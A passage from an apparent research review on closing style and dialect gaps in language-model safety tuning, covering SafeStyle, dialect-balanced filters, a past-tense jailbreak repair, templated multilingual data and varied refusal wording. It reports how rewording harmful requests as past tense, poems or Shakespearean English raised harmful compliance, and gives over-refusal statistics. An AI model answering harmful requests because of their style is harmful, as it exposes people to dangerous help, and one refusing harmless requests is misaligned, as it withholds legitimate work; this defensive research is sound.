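Xiao and colleagues' SafeStyle method adds a few safety examples in the same style as a company's tuning data, so that the model does not learn to treat that style as a cue to comply. For example, a company that tunes a model on 10,000 requests for legal documents would add 50 harmful requests for legal documents, each with a refusal.

The harmful requests come from a public set of red-teaming questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the refusals. For real tuning sets, which have no single style, GPT-4o first extracts the style phrases. The researchers then sample ten common word pairs from those phrases, and GPT-4o works one or more of the pairs into each of the 50 safety examples.

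Xiao and colleagues chose to use 50 list-style safety examples after testing different numbers of them with 10,000 list-style instructions. Adding more reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests further but made its ordinary lists worse.

The most informative baseline uses the safety data in their original mix of styles. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful compliance after tuning, on requests in the tuning style.

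| Tuning style | Llama-3.1-8B: mixed | Llama-3.1-8B: matched | Qwen2.5-3B: mixed | Qwen2.5-3B: matched | Gemma-3-12B: mixed | Gemma-3-12B: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | −3.2 | −3.6 | +4.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Poem | +16.6 | −1.5 | +8.0 | −5.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| News story | +4.5 | −8.2 | +22.6 | −6.0 | −6.7 | −14.1 |
| Legal document | +9.6 | −8.6 | +44.5 | −6.4 | +5.8 | −4.7 |
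| Shakespearean English | −6.9 | −34.0 | −13.7 | −50.5 | +11.2 | −10.5 |
| Computer code | −1.7 | −8.4 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −3.0 |

Matched examples did better in all 18 comparisons. The advantage was smallest for lists in two of the three models, perhaps because the original safety data already include many list requests. The advantage was large for poems and legal documents, which the original data presumably lack. In Shakespearean English, matched examples lowered the rates for Qwen and Llama to well below their starting values, so they also repaired a style gap that predated the tuning.

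Xiao and colleagues also compared SafeStyle with four other defences. One adds a safety instruction only when the model is in use, another freezes the layers most involved in refusal, a third limits how far tuning can change the first words of a reply, and the fourth rewrites safety examples to resemble the tuning data. Across 24 combinations of model and tuning data, SafeStyle's average safety rank was 1.04, which implies that it came first in 23 and second in one. Limiting changes to the first words kept harmful compliance near its starting level in almost every case, but the models learned the new style less well. For Qwen and legal documents, answer quality rose by 11.5 points with this method and 29.7 with SafeStyle.

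The advantage of matched examples over mixed ones shrinks on realistic data. With Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 varied instructions, it was less than a point in all three models. With the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, it was between one and six points.

Xiao and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal when they tested SafeStyle, a gap that also limits the grammar experiment. A model that refused everything in Shakespearean English would get a perfect safety score. Their models didn't do this, since they still answered ordinary requests in the tuned style well, but nobody has checked how they treat a harmless request that sounds dangerous and asks for a poem.

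Xiao and colleagues claim that SafeStyle also works on styles the model hasn't been tuned on. Their evidence is an average over six styles, including the tuning style. After tuning on legal documents, average compliance fell by 1.5 points with matched examples and by 0.9 with mixed ones, but rose by 56 without any defence. A few dozen refusals of any kind seem to stop the general collapse, but matching the style matters for requests in that style.

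If this holds for dialect, a company that tunes a model on conversations with AAE speakers should add refusals of harmful requests written in AAE. Fifty might be enough, though no one seems to have tried it.

### Equal shares of six English varieties

The closest experiment on dialect concerns an image-prompt filter, not a chat model. After their audit, Kim and colleagues trained a filter with the same architecture as NSFW-T on their own harmful and harmless prompts, written in standard English and the five other varieties. They varied the share of training prompts in standard English while keeping the total fixed. Each prompt and its five dialect versions went together into either the training set or the test set, and they repeated each run with ten random starting points.

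They compared equal shares with two methods that a developer can use when dialect data are scarce. One draws each training batch evenly from 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label (harmful or harmless), so the filter sees the few dialect prompts again and again. The other, called GroupDRO, also draws evenly but changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

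$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the filter's loss on prompt $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of prompts in group $g$. The table gives the average gap between the dialects and standard English in the share of harmless prompts flagged, and the accuracy on the worst group.

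| Training data | Method | Gap in harmless prompts flagged | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | Ordinary | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99.5% standard English | Even batches | 3.0 points | 90.8% |
| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 2.9 points | 91.5% |
| Equal shares | Ordinary | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced exposure accounts for most of the improvement and that the worst-group objective adds little. The second claim is well supported, because gaps of 3.0 and 2.9 points are practically the same. The first is less certain, because the results varied widely between starting points. Each gap has a standard error of about two points, so the improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 is smaller than its uncertainty.

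With only 1% of the prompts in dialect, ordinary training reduced the gap to 0.1 points. We calculate that the training set held about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is roughly 42 prompts, or about eight for each of the five dialects. The filter apparently needs very few examples to learn that dialect does not indicate harm.

That may be partly because the task was easy. The harmful prompts come from a benchmark of risky image requests and the harmless ones from captions of everyday photographs. The two sources differ in subject and probably in phrasing, so a filter that reaches almost 100% accuracy may have learned to tell them apart by source. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would make a harder and more useful test, and a filter might need many more dialect examples to do well on it.

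### The past-tense repair of 2024

After their past-tense experiments, Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the first repair of this kind to a chat model, and they also measured over-refusal. They used OpenAI's tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, pairing each rewording with the same one-sentence refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 harmful requests and varied how many ordinary conversations they included with the refusals.

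| Refusals as a share of the tuning data | Total examples (our calculation) | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Near-harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,700 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,900 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,900 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 1,300 | 0% | 61% |

The compliance figures count a request as answered if any of 20 rewordings succeeded. Every run contained the same 394 refusals, so over-refusal rises because there are fewer ordinary conversations to offset them. The 2% run seems to offer the best balance between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare it with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the near-harmful requests and still answered 27% of the harmful ones.

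The over-refusal test probably missed the most likely side effect. Every past-tense request added for safety ended in a refusal, so the model could have learned to refuse past-tense requests even when they are harmless. The test's near-harmful requests came from a benchmark that phrases them as commands, so they were unlikely to reveal this. Harmless past-tense questions, such as how a medieval siege worked, would show whether it happened. The more recent experiments can easily prevent it by including such questions with proper answers.

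### Cheap variation from templates

Writing safety data in many styles by hand is slow, and language models often refuse to reword or translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid both problems by using templates. A model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled slot, as in "How do I make [item] at home?", and translates the result without refusing. It then fills the slot in the target language with harmful items for one set of prompts and harmless ones, such as bread, for another.

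Each request has three templates per language, the translation and two paraphrases, with up to five harmful fillings for each. This expands 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers tuned several open models on a mix of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, then applied preference optimisation using each tuned model's own replies. The table reports each measure before training, after supervised tuning, and after preference optimisation.

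| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Matched harmless requests refused (%) | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |

The first two columns use translated versions of HarmBench, which was not used to create the training data. Harmful compliance fell sharply in all three models. Over-refusal rose after supervised tuning, even though the training data included harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. Preference optimisation then removed most of the rise in Llama but less than half of it in Olmo. On a separate English test, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, though Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of that test's prompts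 are actually harmful.

The drop in mathematics performance is large, and the researchers suspect that the general instructions they mixed in caused it. This is plausible, since Klerings and colleagues varied only the safety data and saw no such loss. A run with the same instructions and no safety data would show whether the instructions are the cause.

The models were safety-trained in 44 languages and tested in 60, so at least 16 of the test languages were new to them in safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues report gains in the new languages close to those in the trained ones, which is the most important result for dialect. If refusal can carry over to a language with no refusals in the training data, it may well carry over to an unfamiliar dialect of English, which is much closer to what the model has seen.

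One reason for caution is that the same model wrote and translated all the templates. Translation therefore changes the words but keeps much the same sentence patterns, in a fairly standard written variety with little slang or regional grammar. Part of the gain could also come from a general rise in refusals. Olmo ended up refusing about seven times as many harmless requests as before, and a model like that will do better on harmful requests in any language.

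### Varying the refusals

All these experiments vary the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests fixed and varied the refusals. They tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Most of the original refusals consist of a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation, and Kim and Kim changed or removed the stock sentence.

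| Form of the refusal in training (Llama-3.1-8B) | Harmful requests answered, two tests | Near-harmful requests answered, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Neutral fixed opening, then explanation | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| One of 15 differently worded sentences, then explanation | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

Varying the stock sentence let the model answer about 15 more of every 100 near-harmful requests without answering more harmful ones. Treating the first test in each pair as a single comparison, we calculate that $d'$, a measure of how well the model separates the two kinds of request, rises from about 1.8 to 2.2. The model therefore got better at telling them apart, and did not just refuse less often. Dropping the sentence worked even better, but the model also gave a few more harmful answers on one test.

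After training with the neutral opening "Thank you for asking!", the model still refused far more near-harmful requests than it did after training on explanations alone. Using the same opening in every safety example seems to be part of the problem, whatever its wording. A fixed opening is easy to predict from a single alarming word, so training does less to teach the model to work out what the user wants.

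Kim and Kim tested that idea by adding the stock sentence only to training examples that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". The resulting model became less willing to answer harmless requests with that word, like those about photography. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 60% to 36% for "money", and it mostly held steady for the other words. (The "money" figure fell in every version, so the word may be unusually sensitive.)

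More varied requests lower harmful compliance in the added styles, while more varied refusals lower over-refusal. Combining them might offset the over-refusal that tends to come with extra safety data. But Kim and Kim tested harmful requests mostly in ordinary benchmark wording, so it is unknown whether varied refusals help with requests phrased in slang, in dialect or as conditionals. Safety data also made up a fifth of their tuning set, far more than in real post-training, which probably made over-refusal worse.

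### Rewriting the message into standard English

A developer could leave the safety data unchanged and have a second model rewrite each message in neutral standard English, so that the chat model sees only the rewritten version. If refusal works best in that variety, every user would then get the model's best refusal behavior.

Kim and colleagues ran a back-translation check on their prompts, and the results suggest that rewriting can remove the effect of dialect on a filter. They also propose a version inside the network, in which small trained adapters move a model's representation of dialect text towards that of standard English.

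For people who speak a dialect, though, rewriting has costs that speakers of standard English never pay.

The rewriter will sometimes change a message's meaning, as probably happened with some of the exam questions that researchers converted into AAE and back. If it turned "My bread be burning on the bottom" into "My bread is burning", a user who wanted baking advice would get a reply about turning off the oven. The chat model can't detect the mistake because it receives only the rewritten message.

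Some requests are about the dialect itself. A songwriter who wants help with a verse in AAE, or a novelist checking a character's Singlish, needs the model to read the words as written.

The rewriter might also refuse to process harmless dialect text that it classifies as aggressive. The user's request could then be blocked by either the rewriter or the main model.

Rewriting also doesn't remove the errors a model makes in standard English. If the rewriter also turned conditionals into plain commands, Gemma-2 2B would refuse more of the harmful ones, but it would also refuse about three times as many near-harmful ones.

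A less harmful arrangement would send the rewritten copy only to a safety check and let the chat model answer the original. A bad rewrite could then cause a wrong refusal but not a wrong answer. Dialect speakers would still get the extra refusals, and the developer would have less reason to collect the data that would make the rewriter unnecessary.

### Holding a style out of training

Users write in far more styles than any developer can put in a training set, so the value of varied safety data depends on whether refusal carries over to styles that were left out. Most of these experiments can't show this, because the researchers tested the same styles they added. In the Llama experiment, the same model, with the same instructions, wrote the grammatical variants for both training and testing. The image filter was trained and tested on the same six varieties, and the GPT-3.5 repair added refusals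 of past-tense requests and then tested past-tense requests. These experiments show that refusal carries over to new harmful subjects in a familiar style, which is useful but was less in doubt.

In the runs that used a single style, safety training mostly transferred poorly to other styles. Training a model to refuse requests phrased as commands hardly changed its responses to requests phrased as conditionals, and a filter trained only on standard English flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect. These runs can't show whether training on seven forms prepares a model for an eighth better than training on one does.

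To find out, researchers could train three versions of a model for each style $s$, with the same number of safety examples in each. One version gets safety data in standard English commands only, one gets every style except $s$, and one gets every style including $s$. They would then test all three on harmful requests in style $s$ and compute the share of the possible improvement that comes without any examples of it:

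$$T_s = \frac{C_{\text{commands}} - C_{\text{without } s}}{C_{\text{commands}} - C_{\text{with } s}}$$

Here each $C$ is a harmful compliance rate in style $s$. For conditionals, the published rates are 85% after training on commands only and 8% after training on varied grammar. If a model trained on the other seven forms answered 35% of harmful conditionals, $T_s$ would be $(85-35)/(85-8)$, or about 0.65. The measure is useless for statements, because training on command refusals had already closed the gap between the two rates.

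The researchers would need to give the same models near-harmful requests in style $s$, since a model can comply with fewer harmful requests because it refuses more of everything. These counts are invented and use 100 requests of each kind in the held-out style.

| Safety data | Harmful refused | Near-harmful refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 60 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Other styles added, good transfer | 90 | 10 | 2.6 |
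| Other styles added, more refusal | 90 | 40 | 1.5 |

The two models with added styles look identical when compared only on harmful requests, but the one in the last row is worse than the starting model at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Holding out only past-tense questions would make transfer look easy, because a model trained on present-tense and future-tense questions has already seen very similar ones. A more convincing test would hold out every question style, or every dialect. Someone other than the author of the training data should write the test requests, and native speakers should write those in a dialect.

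These experiments need little computing time on small models. Klerings and colleagues report about five hours per training run on two graphics processors, so leaving out each of the eight forms in turn, plus the two comparison runs, would take about 50 hours. The image filter's results varied enough between starting points that each run needs repeating several times, which brings the total to a week or two. For English dialects, Kim and colleagues have already released their paired prompts, so researchers could immediately train a filter on standard English and four of the varieties and test it on the fifth. Running the experiment on a chat model would require harmful and near-harmful requests written in each dialect, and nobody seems to have collected those yet.
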